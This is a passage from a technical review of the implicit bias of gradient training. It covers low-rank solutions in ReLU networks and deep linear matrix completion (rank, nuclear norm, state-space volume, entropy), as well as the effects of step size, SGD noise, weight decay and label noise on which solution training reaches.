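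In the limit, each hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of the training inputs, and each input's coefficient depends on whether it activates the unit. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each unit ends up active on exactly the inputs whose class matches the sign of its output weight. All units with the same output sign therefore have the same weight vector, so the hidden-layer weight matrix has at most two distinct rows.

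This result does not depend on the starting weights because the weights eventually grow far larger than they were at the start, though this may take an extremely long time. Vardi describes work on diagonal linear classifiers, where each coefficient is a product of its own weights, as in the models above. In these classifiers, large starting weights still lead to the kernel-regime solution if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰.

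For 100 training inputs with independent Gaussian entries and γ = ½, the assumption about the inputs requires roughly 100 million entries per input. Low rank can also reduce accuracy on new inputs, because the limiting network separates the classes with a flat boundary even when the true boundary is not flat. Frei and colleagues give a noisy version of XOR on which such a network fits the training data but classifies only half of new inputs correctly.

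The paper's second theorem covers ordinary gradient descent and does require small starting weights. It bounds the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Very small components barely affect this ratio. For a smoothed leaky ReLU, one step reduces the stable rank to at most a constant independent of network size, and it stays bounded afterward. When the starting weights are tiny, the weights after the first step come almost entirely from that step, which moves all the units along nearly the same line.

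Frei and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs do not meet the assumption. With standard starting weights, the stable rank never fell below 74.0. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it fell to 3.25. Training and test accuracy barely changed, so the lower rank did not improve generalisation there.

The evidence for squared error is more mixed. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that on perpendicular inputs, under some further assumptions, gradient flow approaches a sequence of jumps between saddles as α tends to zero, and each saddle has a rank one higher than the last. But Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow does not generally minimise the rank of the weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small data sets.

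Most proofs of saddle-to-saddle training cover linear networks or two-layer nonlinear networks with specially chosen data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cites a result on the first saddle that a wider class of networks reaches after leaving the origin. It describes what happens later in training, especially in deeper networks, as an open question.

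## Matrix completion: is the preference for low rank or for large volume?

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The known entries do not determine the missing ones, so the result depends on which solution the method finds. A deep linear network represents the matrix as a product X = W_N⋯W₁ of N square layers. Training adjusts these layers to reduce half the sum of squared errors over the known entries of X. From small starting weights, training usually ends near a matrix of low rank, because some components grow before others. Researchers disagree about whether the matrices that training reaches are distinguished by their rank, their norm, or the volume around them in the space of products.

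### Low-rank solutions have fewer dimensions

Suppose X has two rows and two columns, the diagonal entries x₁₁ and x₂₂ are known and nonzero, and the network has two layers. There are 8 weights and two constraints. The entry x₁₁ is the first row of W₂ times the first column of W₁, and x₂₂ is the second row times the second column, so the two constraints involve different weights. Their gradients are independent at every solution, so the solution set has 8 − 2 = 6 dimensions everywhere. The set is also connected, because one can continuously stretch and rotate a row and its matching column into any other pair with the same product. So the question is where in this single set the flow ends.

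A solution has rank one if x₁₂x₂₁ = x₁₁x₂₂. This extra equation removes one dimension, so the rank-one solutions form a five-dimensional part of the six-dimensional set. With N layers, the rank-one solutions have dimension 4N − 3 and the full set has dimension 4N − 2.

The count for larger matrices is similar. If X is invertible and has d rows, one can choose N − 1 invertible layers freely, and they determine the last one. With k known entries, the invertible solutions therefore have Nd² − k dimensions. For a 20 × 20 matrix with a known diagonal and two layers, this is 780 of the 800 dimensions of weight space. Rank-one matrices with that diagonal form a 19-dimensional family. Each has a 490-dimensional set of factorisations, compared with 400 for an invertible matrix, because neither layer has to be invertible. The rank-one solutions therefore have 19 + 490 = 509 dimensions, still far fewer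 than 780.

Gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of ending exactly on the rank-one part, as with the sparse solutions in the previous section, though it may end very close to it.

### How close to low rank training ends

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, simulated this flow for balanced layers, which satisfy W_{p+1}ᵀW_{p+1} = W_pW_pᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the two sides, as it conserves u² − v² in the two-weight network. Balanced layers all have the same singular values, which are the N-th roots of those of X. The starting products had independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 0.001. "Small" refers to the product here, since at depth 10 a singular value of 0.001 in X corresponds to about 0.5 in every layer.

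They measured closeness to low rank with the effective rank, which is computed by dividing the singular values by their sum, taking the entropy of the resulting fractions and exponentiating it. A matrix with m equal nonzero singular values has effective rank m, and one with singular values 9 and 1 has effective rank 1.38.

For 20 × 20 matrices with a known diagonal, the effective rank could have been as high as 20. In about 300 runs per depth, training already strongly favoured low effective rank at depth 3. At depth 10, nearly all outcomes were close to rank one. The distribution was almost identical in the limit of infinite depth, where there are no layers but the equation for the product still makes sense.

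In the 2 × 2 experiments, Cohen and colleagues fixed the diagonal at 0.587 and 1.447 and ran about 3,000 simulations at each of the depths 5, 10, 20 and infinity. The endpoints clustered near the curve x₁₂x₂₁ = 0.850, where X has rank one, and more tightly at greater depth. They were densest near the two vertices of this hyperbola, where the missing entries are both about 0.92 or both about −0.92.

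In another experiment, only x₂₁ was missing, so exactly one completion had rank one. All 1,000 runs at infinite depth converged to that completion, within numerical precision.

### A symmetric case with an exact answer

These findings are numerical. *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (Menon, 2024) includes the open problem of proving that the flow in the 2 × 2 diagonal case converges to rank-one matrices from suitable starting points. *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (Chen, Kotwal and Menon, 2025) adds that the limit is known to exist, but that there is not yet a method for identifying it.

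A symmetric special case does have an exact answer. Let both known entries be 1, and start from a matrix with a in both diagonal positions and b in both others, where a > |b|. The flow preserves this form. The singular values are a + b and a − b, and each obeys

dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N)(1 − a).

The factor 1 − a is the same for both singular values. At depth 2, their ratio therefore never changes. At greater depth, the flow instead conserves the difference between their values of σ^(−(1−2/N)), which becomes the difference between their reciprocals at infinite depth. Training stops when a = 1, so the two singular values then add up to 2. If they start at 0.002 and 0.001, they end as follows:

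| Depth | Smaller singular value | Missing entries | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.0029 | 0.997 | 1.01 |
| Infinite | 0.0020 | 0.998 | 1.01 |

With two layers, gradient descent does not favor low rank here, however small the starting weights. With three or more, smaller starting weights bring the matrix it reaches closer to rank one, unless the two singular values start exactly equal.

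The smaller singular value never reaches zero, even in the limit. The same holds for every invertible balanced start in this 2 × 2 problem, at any finite depth, if the flow converges to a solution. Near a solution the error shrinks exponentially, so the total error over the rest of training is finite, which is not enough to drive a singular value to zero. One can still hope to prove that the end point approaches rank one as the starting product shrinks.

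Not all starts end near rank one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, at infinite depth, if the flow is pushed slightly away from any invertible solution, it returns to the solution set at a rate of at least the square of the smallest singular value. A start close to an invertible solution therefore ends at one nearby, so the preference for low rank depends on starting from small weights.

### The nuclear norm and a case against it

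An older explanation is that training favours solutions with a small norm, usually taken to be the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). In *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, Menon and Yu (2025) cite earlier work that uses this norm to characterise the bias of two-layer networks.

The 2 × 2 problem with ones on the diagonal allows an exact check at depth 2, this time without assuming a symmetric start. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rows of W₂, and c₁ and c₂ for the columns of W₁. The loss splits into two separate problems:

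L = ½(r₁·c₁ − 1)² + ½(r₂·c₂ − 1)².

In each problem, as long as r·c is below 1, the sum r + c grows without changing direction and the difference r − c shrinks. As the starting weights tend to zero, r₁ and c₁ therefore both end at the unit vector in the direction of their initial sum, and r₂ and c₂ both end at the unit vector in the direction of theirs. Both missing entries then equal the cosine of the angle between these two unit vectors.

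The final singular values are 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ, where θ is that angle, so the nuclear norm is always 2. No matrix with this diagonal has a smaller nuclear norm, because the nuclear norm is never less than the sum of the diagonal entries. The norm account is therefore right about which solutions are possible end points, but it can't predict which one a run reaches, since they all have the same norm. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, θ is uniformly distributed, and a third of runs end with missing entries between −½ and ½, well away from rank one.

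The norm account is harder to defend when low rank requires large entries. Cohen and colleagues cite Razin and Cohen (2020), who observed training approaching low-rank matrices while the norms grew without bound. This can happen with a 2 × 2 matrix in which x₁₂ = x₂₁ = 1 and x₂₂ = 0 are known and x₁₁ is missing. Every solution has determinant −1, so none has rank one. The nuclear norm of a solution is √(x₁₁² + 4), which is smallest at x₁₁ = 0, where both singular values are 1.

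With balanced layers, no singular value can reach zero in finite time, so the determinant keeps its sign. Suppose it starts positive, as it does for half of all Gaussian starting products, and the loss tends to zero. Then x₁₁x₂₂ must stay larger than x₁₂x₂₁. Since x₁₂x₂₁ approaches 1 and x₂₂ approaches 0, x₁₁ must grow without bound. The smaller singular value tends to zero at the same time, so the matrix approaches the set of rank-one matrices while every norm diverges. These starts therefore lead to no end point, as in the earlier examples with solutions at infinity.

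### Volume in the space of products

Cohen and colleagues propose that training from small weights favours regions of large state-space volume. To define this volume, they measure the distance between two nearby products by how far the balanced layers must move to turn one into the other.

The volume is large near low rank because small singular values of X change little when the layers change. If X has a singular value σ, each of the N layers has the corresponding singular value σ^(1/N). Changing σ by a small amount δ requires changing each layer's singular value by δσ^(1/N − 1)/N, which is much larger than δ when σ is close to zero. Nearly identical products can therefore have layers that are far apart, so a small region of matrices near low rank has a large volume.

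For d singular values, the ratio of state-space volume to ordinary volume at X is

v(X) = (σ₁⋯σ_d)^(−(N−1)/N) × ∏_{i<j} N(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²).

The first factor comes from changes to the singular values, and it diverges when any of them tends to zero. The product over pairs comes from rotations of the singular vectors. As the depth goes to infinity, the first factor becomes 1/(σ₁⋯σ_d) and the numerator for each pair becomes 2 log(σᵢ/σⱼ).

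The divergence is stronger in deeper networks. In the 2 × 2 problem, v grows like t^(−(N−1)/N) as the distance t from the rank-one curve shrinks, so the volume within distance t is proportional to t^(1/N). Along a short stretch of the curve, a strip of width 0.001 has 1 per cent of the ordinary area of a strip of width 0.1, but about 10 per cent of its state-space volume at depth 2 and about 63 per cent at depth 10. At infinite depth, both strips have infinite volume. This increasing concentration of volume near the curve agrees with the tighter clustering in simulations of deeper networks.

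The density also varies along the curve. When the diagonal entries are 1, the missing entries of a rank-one solution are γ and 1/γ. At infinite depth and a distance of 0.001 from the curve, v is about 5.7 times higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 3. This is consistent with the clustering at the corners, but so is a preference for small norm, because the corners are the rank-one solutions with the smallest nonzero singular value.

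State-space volume measures regions of product matrices regardless of their loss, unlike the low-loss volume in the earlier sections. The formula for v contains neither the known entries nor the starting distribution.

### Two cases where exact rank cannot decide

To separate the effect of volume from that of rank, Cohen and colleagues constructed problems in which many solutions have the lowest possible rank. One is a 3 × 3 matrix with six known entries. It has no rank-one completion, and its rank-two completions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of missing entries. Most of 500 runs at infinite depth, from starting entries with standard deviation 0.02, ended near one rank-two matrix, M. A preference for low rank alone would not explain this, because every point on the surface has rank two.

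They then estimated the volume around M and around 24 other rank-two solutions. Because the volume near such points can be infinite, they sampled small cubes of side 0.001 and discarded matrices whose smallest singular value was below 0.00001. M had the most volume around it, and the differences spanned several orders of magnitude. They caution that they picked M arbitrarily from within the cluster, so other points there might have even more volume around them.

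For the known entries in the paper, the missing entries of M are about 1.09, −0.22 and −1.89, which make its first and third rows proportional. The second row points in a different direction but is much shorter, with a length of about 0.31 against 2.47 and 3.01 for the other two. The nonzero singular values of M are therefore about 3.90 and 0.16, so M is nearly rank one. Setting the same three entries to 0, −0.17 and 0 gives another rank-two solution, with singular values of about 2.88 and 1.47. Its missing entries are much smaller, but its nuclear norm is 4.36, against 4.07 for M.

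The 3 × 3 experiment shows that exact rank is too coarse a predictor. But it does not separate the effect of volume from that of effective rank or nuclear norm, because M is also lower than this alternative on both. The 24 comparison points are not a demanding test either. Two of their missing entries came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, so most of these matrices have much larger entries than M.

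The second problem removes differences in rank. A balanced flow that starts at rank one stays at rank one, so Cohen and colleagues kept only the largest singular component of each random starting matrix. They used the 2 × 2 problem with diagonal entries 0.587 and 1.447, at depth 20. On rank-one matrices, the volume density is proportional to σ^(−3(N−1)/N), where σ is the only nonzero singular value. The density no longer diverges at any solution, but it is highest where σ is smallest, at the two corners with missing entries ±0.92 and σ = 2.034. The outcomes of 1,072 runs concentrated there, as predicted.

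For a rank-one matrix, however, σ is also the nuclear norm. The density falls as the norm rises, so the matrices with the largest volume are also those with the smallest norm, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Counting outcomes by σ would show a concentration near its minimum in any case, because σ changes slowly there. On the positive branch, every solution with x₁₂ between 0.71 and 1.20 has a σ within 3 per cent of the smallest value.

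### Does volume predict how often each solution occurs?

Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the probability of ending in a region is proportional to its state-space volume, which would be a stronger version of the proposal. They write that they are not ready to make the relation quantitative. Their theorems establish the volume formula and the attraction of invertible solutions, but not the probability of reaching each region.

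The exact two-layer solution provides a test, and the first result is striking. When the missing entries both equal b and the diagonal entries are 1, the singular values are 1 + b and 1 − b. At depth 2 the volume density is then

v = 1/√(1 − b²).

For small Gaussian starting weights, b is the cosine of a uniformly distributed angle, so b has probability density 1/(π√(1 − b²)). This exactly matches the volume density along this line of solutions.

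But volume does not predict the line itself. The density is positive at solutions with unequal missing entries, and it diverges along the whole rank-one curve, including the point where the missing entries are 3 and 1/3. Yet as the starting weights tend to zero, the two-layer flow does not end at solutions with unequal missing entries. Here the norm determines the set of possible end points, and volume happens to match how often the flow ends in each part of that set.

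The match along the line also disappears at depth 3, where about 24 per cent of the volume density on the line lies between b = −½ and b = ½. In the symmetric family, the endpoint from almost every start with two positive eigenvalues approaches b = 1 or b = −1 as the scale of the start shrinks, so the share that ends between −½ and ½ tends to zero. Volume density does shift towards low rank with depth, as the outcomes do, but less completely.

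The density alone could not give basin shares, because it is the same for every initialisation scale, while the outcome of gradient descent depends on that scale. Large starting weights near an invertible solution stay near it, while small starting weights may end close to rank one.

### What the entropy formula adds

Menon and Yu calculate a different volume. A fixed product X has many balanced factorisations, because one can insert a rotation between two layers and its inverse next to it without changing the product. For an invertible X, these factorisations form a set of (N − 1)d(d − 1)/2 dimensions. They define the entropy S(X) as the logarithm of that set's volume and prove that, when the singular values are distinct,

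S(X) = constant + ½ Σ_{i<j} log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)/(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))].

Although the entropy and state-space volume have similar ingredients, they behave quite differently near low rank. The entropy remains finite when one singular value tends to zero and the others stay positive and distinct. For a 2 × 2 matrix at depth 2, it is a constant plus half the logarithm of the nuclear norm, so it increases with the norm. The identity matrix and matrices very close to the rank-one matrix of all ones both fit a diagonal of ones, but at depth 10 the identity's set of balanced factorisations is about 1.7 times as large, so the size of this set favours the invertible solution.

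The entropy has no effect on the gradient flow of the loss alone, which is what Cohen and colleagues simulated. It enters if random noise moves the layers among factorisations of the same product. Because these factorisations form a curved set, small random steps along its tangent directions tend to push the layers outward, much as a walker who keeps stepping along the tangent of a circle drifts away from its centre. With suitable noise of this kind, the product follows the gradient flow of the free energy

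F(X) = E(X) − S(X)/β,

where E is the loss and a larger β means less noise. Menon and Yu conjecture that, in problems such as matrix completion, the solutions that gradient descent reaches are the limits of the minimisers of F as the noise tends to zero. Menon suggests that rounding errors could supply the noise.

Chen and colleagues prove their results for a different class of losses, those that depend only on the singular values, through an increasing function of a sum of identical convex terms. For these losses, they prove that the free energy is lowest where all the singular values are equal and positive. For the loss ½(σ₁² + σ₂²) at depth 2, both singular values at the minimum equal 1/(2√β), or 0.05 when β is 100. The minimiser has full rank at every positive noise level, so the theorem does not imply a preference for low rank.

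The loss in matrix completion depends on individual entries, and Chen and colleagues leave open what role entropy plays there. In the 2 × 2 diagonal problem, if both missing entries equal w, the loss is zero for every w, but the formula gives an entropy that grows without bound as w increases. The free energy therefore has no minimum at any positive noise level, so there are no minimisers whose limit could determine a solution. The conjecture would need a further condition, such as a bound on the size of the weights, to apply to this case.

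## What step size and noise change

In practical training, finite steps and noise can each lead to a different solution from the one gradient flow would reach from the same starting weights, even though the loss is the same.

### Why sharp solutions lose their starts

As at a saddle, each step of gradient descent near a minimum multiplies the distance from it along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. With a larger step size, the weights overshoot and land further away on the other side. A minimum is therefore stable only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

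Zero eigenvalues don't make a solution unstable, because a small move along a solution set leads to another solution. In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the sharpness at a solution is u² + v². With a step size of 0.25, the stable solutions are those with u² + v² below 8. On the positive branch, they form the arc from about (0.36, 2.81) to (2.81, 0.36). Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that the starting weights that lead to solutions beyond the stability limit have zero total volume.

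For example, gradient flow from (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2. Gradient descent with a step size of η = 0.25 ends near (2.34, 0.43), where the sharpness is 5.7. If e is the error uv − 1, one step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e², whereas gradient flow keeps this difference constant. Each overshoot therefore brings the two weights closer in size.

A finite step can also change which branch gradient descent reaches. Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηe, which is negative if e is greater than 1/η. From (2.4, 2.4), gradient flow reaches (1, 1), but gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 jumps across the origin and ends at (−1, −1). If the starting weights are independent Gaussians centred on zero, half of the starts that converge still reach each branch, by symmetry, but the basins have different shapes from those of gradient flow.

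Stability depends on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, not on how many eigenvalues are zero. Suppose a network with three weights has a plane of solutions with eigenvalues 10, 0 and 0, and a separate solution point with eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent that starts near the point converges to it, but gradient descent that starts near the plane moves away, even though the plane has two more dimensions.

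### Near the largest usable step

Liang and Montúfar also calculate how large the step can be for any given start. In the two-weight network with η below 1, their condition for convergence simplifies to

u² + v² − ηuv < 4/η − η.

Gradient descent reaches a solution from almost every starting point inside this ellipse and from almost none outside it. The largest usable step size from (3, 0) is about 0.42.

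Close to the ellipse, the end point depends sensitively on the start. Every disc around a point on the ellipse, however small, contains some starts that lead to solutions with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. Those outcomes have probability zero, but for any range of sharpness between 2 and 2/η, a random start in the disc has a positive probability of reaching a stable solution in that range. No simple rule, such as a preference for small weights or flat solutions, predicts the end point there.

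The ellipse is smooth, but adding a penalty of (a/2)(u² + v²) to the loss makes the boundary between convergence and divergence fractal, with detail at every scale. Liang and Montúfar prove this for a desired output y when a is positive and at most the smaller of 1/η − |y| and 1/(2η). A suitable projection of the boundary consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. In one example, they estimate its fractal dimension as 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve.

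The copies arise because the update folds weight space. On the line where both weights equal s, an unpenalised step with y = 1 replaces s with s + ηs(1 − s²). This is cubic in s, so up to three starting values can land on the same point. Repeated folding brings distant starting points together and separates close ones.

With y = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the penalty reduces the solution curve to two points, near (0.55, 0.55) and (−0.55, −0.55). Gradient descent with a sufficiently small step reaches the nearer point from almost every start. With larger steps it may reach the farther one, and near parts of the fractal boundary every small neighbourhood contains starts that lead to each point. The step size can therefore affect which of two separate minima gradient descent reaches, not just where it ends on a curve.

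Liang and Montúfar tested for the same behaviour in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. With moderately large steps, the final sharpness was close to 2/η. With still larger steps, it varied erratically and took almost every value below that limit. The final loss also formed fractal patterns across two-dimensional slices of the space of starting weights. These runs lasted at most 5,000 steps. The proofs about the end point cover only matrix factorisation, and in the general case they also require special starting weights.

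### The same start under different minimisers

Algorithms that add momentum or estimate curvature change the basins further. In the three-atom model from earlier, Asenjo and colleagues also tested FIRE, a method that builds up speed as it moves downhill. It reached a different minimum from steepest descent for 3.7 per cent of starts with short steps, and for 11.2 per cent when steps could be five times as long.

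As the number of dimensions grows, different minimisers rapidly become less likely to reach the same minimum from the same start. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared several minimisers with an accurate numerical solution of the steepest-descent equation, using 10,000 random starts for each of several system sizes from 8 to 4,096 soft disks. Beyond about 64 disks, FIRE and L-BFGS (which estimates curvature) almost never reached the same minimum as steepest descent. Gradient descent with a commonly used step-size setting also reached a different minimum almost every time beyond 128 disks. The methods agreed well only for starts very close to a minimum.

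These errors did not cancel out, so they changed the share of starts that reached each minimum. The fast minimisers reached lower-energy minima on average, and the large basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured appeared even larger under those methods. The altered shares are a measurement error for a physicist who wants the steepest-descent basins, but they are the relevant shares for a network trained with such a method.

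The comparison also casts doubt on some earlier measurements of sphere packings, including the 2016 study of basin shapes, which used FIRE. That study's broad conclusion still looks sound, because the accurate solver also found basins with long extensions far from their minima. But the solver found no fractal basins. The apparent fractality in this system came from the minimisers, and Suryadevara and colleagues warn against assuming that basins in machine learning are fractal. This is compatible with Liang and Montúfar's result, because their fractal boundary arises under gradient descent with large steps, not under gradient flow.

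### One start, several possible ends

Stochastic gradient descent can reach different minima from the same start, depending on which examples it samples. For a solution set S, let p(θ₀) be the probability that a run from θ₀ ends in S. Under gradient flow, p is 0 or 1, and the basin is the set of starts where p is 1. Under SGD, p can also lie between 0 and 1, so the basin is no longer a fixed region, and the basin share becomes the average of p over the initialisation distribution.

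For example, the loss x²(1 − x)² has minima at 0 and 1, and gradient flow from 0.45 always ends at 0. If a random first step moves the weight 0.1 left or right with equal probability before gradient flow begins, runs from 0.45 end at each minimum half the time. Fixing the random seed would make each run deterministic again, but the basins would depend on the seed.

If the noise persists, it can also carry the weights out of a basin. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that when the step size η is small, such a jump should generally take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. The probability of ending in each basin can therefore depend on when training stops. At an exact fit, ordinary SGD has no noise, because every example's gradient is zero. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, prevents an exact fit, so the noise persists.

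### Jumps from high rank to low rank

*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies how this persistent noise affects matrix completion in deep linear networks. With N layers, weight decay acts on the product matrix like a penalty on the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/N. When N is at least three, the penalty rises so steeply from zero that a singular value of zero tends to stay zero. The loss then has local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights has a positive probability of reaching any of them.

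Lower-rank minima form sets of lower dimension. For example, a three-layer network with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers can represent a 2 × 2 matrix. For a given rank-one matrix, each hidden layer can use any unit vector in 100 dimensions, which gives 2 × 99 = 198 free directions. A rank-two matrix needs two perpendicular unit vectors in each hidden layer, which gives 2 × (99 + 98) = 394 free directions.

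Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but not back. For each rank r, they define a region of weights that are bounded, nearly balanced between layers and close to rank r or less. If the weight decay and the step size are small enough, SGD never leaves this region once inside. If r is at least 1, SGD eventually enters the region from any starting weights with probability one.

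A jump can happen because SGD picks known entries at random and may, by chance, pick from only r columns for a long time. Weight decay then shrinks the other columns almost to zero. Fitting the data can't easily restore them, because the gradient that would enlarge a small singular value s of a layer is proportional to s^(N−1), while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to s. With three or more layers, weight decay is stronger when s is small enough. With two layers, both effects are proportional to s, so this argument doesn't show that the columns would stay near zero.

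The proof guarantees a jump only over extremely long times. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the guaranteed probability of reaching rank one within T steps is 2⁻ᵀ, where T is at least of order 1/(η × weight decay) and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.2 and weight decay of 0.1, the probability is roughly 2⁻⁵⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof also assumes SGD can pick the same entry repeatedly. Most training shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass, which rules out long runs of picks from a few columns. Training indefinitely doesn't help either, because the rank eventually falls to one or less even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

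In the experiments, the known entries were 1, 1 and a small number b, so the matrix had rank one only if the fourth entry was 1/b. With b = 0.25 and the settings above, a three-layer network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps, far sooner than the bound suggests. At different times during training, Wang and Jacot branched off runs with weaker weight decay and smaller steps. Only the branches from after the jump filled in the fourth entry correctly. With b = 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

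These jumps contradict the idea that training generally moves towards sets of higher dimension, at least in this model. But the experiments used large steps and strong weight decay to make jumps likely, so they do not isolate the effect of noise.

### Collapse to simpler subnetworks

Even without weight decay, noise can also attract training to simpler networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of weights that SGD cannot leave. If a hidden unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, their gradients are zero on every batch. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

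Such a set can attract nearby weights if the noise shrinks in proportion to their distance from the set. Suppose a weight repeatedly grows or shrinks by 50 per cent with equal probability. Its average across runs stays the same, but one increase and one decrease leave 75 per cent of the original value, so in a typical run the weight tends to zero.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. They add continuous noise of size ζ|x|. Near zero, the gradient makes log |x| grow at rate 1, while the noise reduces that rate by ζ²/2. If ζ exceeds √2, the weight therefore collapses to the local maximum, where the loss is 1/4. More generally, in one dimension, the set attracts the weight if the noise outweighs any downward curvature of the loss. The noise term is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. In many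 dimensions, they prove only a sufficient condition for attraction.

Collapse appeared in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where many units in the same layer ended up with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, which the ratio of step size to batch size does not explain.

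The collapse may help generalisation. In a linear model, Chen and colleagues show that noise prevents the network from learning components of the data weaker than a threshold proportional to the step size. If the step size later drops, some of these components can start to grow, but they start so close to zero that they take a long time to have much effect. In the image classifiers, a longer initial phase with large steps left fewer independent units and led to higher test accuracy after the step size dropped.

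These results are harder to interpret as evidence about dimension than the rank jumps. The attracting set has fewer dimensions than weight space, but it need not contain any solutions, as the collapse to a local maximum shows. If the smaller network fits the data, the solution set around it may still have many dimensions, because the incoming weights of idle units can vary freely. A small number of independent units therefore does not show that training reached a lower-dimensional solution set.

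### Drift under label noise

Training with label noise adds a new random error, +δ or −δ, to the desired output at every step. The gradient keeps fluctuating even when the network fits the true data exactly, and the weights can drift along the solution set.

In the two-weight network, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e², where e now includes the label noise. Near a solution, e² averages about δ² if the step size is small, so u² − v² shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²δ² per step. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, it takes about 40,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value. Weights that gradient flow would leave at (2.06, 0.49) reach about (1.41, 0.71) by then and approach (1, 1) after several times as many steps. With label noise and small steps, almost every start on the positive side eventually ends near (1, 1), which gradient flow reaches only from starts with u = v > 0.

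Li and colleagues derive the general rule that noise makes the weights drift along the solution set towards solutions with a smaller Hessian trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). The noise pushes the weights off the set and the gradient pulls them back, but the two effects do not quite cancel because the curvature changes along the set. In the two-weight network, the trace is u² + v², which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps. The theorem assumes a smooth solution set of constant dimension, so it covers movement within a set but not the choice between sets of different dimensions.

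For the earlier model with coefficients β_i = u_i² − v_i², Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent with label noise recovers sparse coefficients from almost any starting weights, however large, when the inputs are random. The number of examples required is of the same order as for gradient descent without noise from small starting weights.

This preference for sparse solutions differs from the one that small starting weights produce. With the single example x = (1, 2) and desired output 2, gradient flow from small equal weights ends near β = (0, 1). The Hessian trace weights each coefficient by its squared input, so it is proportional to |β₁| + 4|β₂|. This is 4 at (0, 1) and 2 at (2, 0), where it is smallest among the solutions. Label noise with small steps therefore moves the weights from the sparse solution near (0, 1) towards the one at (2, 0).

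Recent work extends the theory to other networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that label noise shrinks the first-layer weights and moves the network out of the kernel regime. The proof requires a step size below 1/C⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C; even with C = 2, the limit would be about 10⁻²⁹. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels changed at random at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5 per cent, and removing a given share of the weights reduced accuracy less. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that label noise can also help when the useful signal in the data is weak, by preventing the network from fully memorising the irrelevant part of its inputs. Neither result measures the dimension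 of a solution set.

Not all noise favours simpler solutions. *On the Analysis of Trajectories of Gradient Descent* (2018) claims that adding noise to the gradient in linear networks raises the rank of the product matrix until it reaches full rank. One reason for the difference is that noise in every direction is still present when the matrix has low rank, and immediately makes its zero singular values nonzero, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model the noise disappears at the simpler network, so the weights can stay there. The 2018 paper also claims that the rank never falls under ordinary SGD with two layers. This need not conflict with the one-way jumps, which require at least three layers and weight decay. Those jumps bring the weights close to a lower rank without necessarily making any singular value exactly zero.
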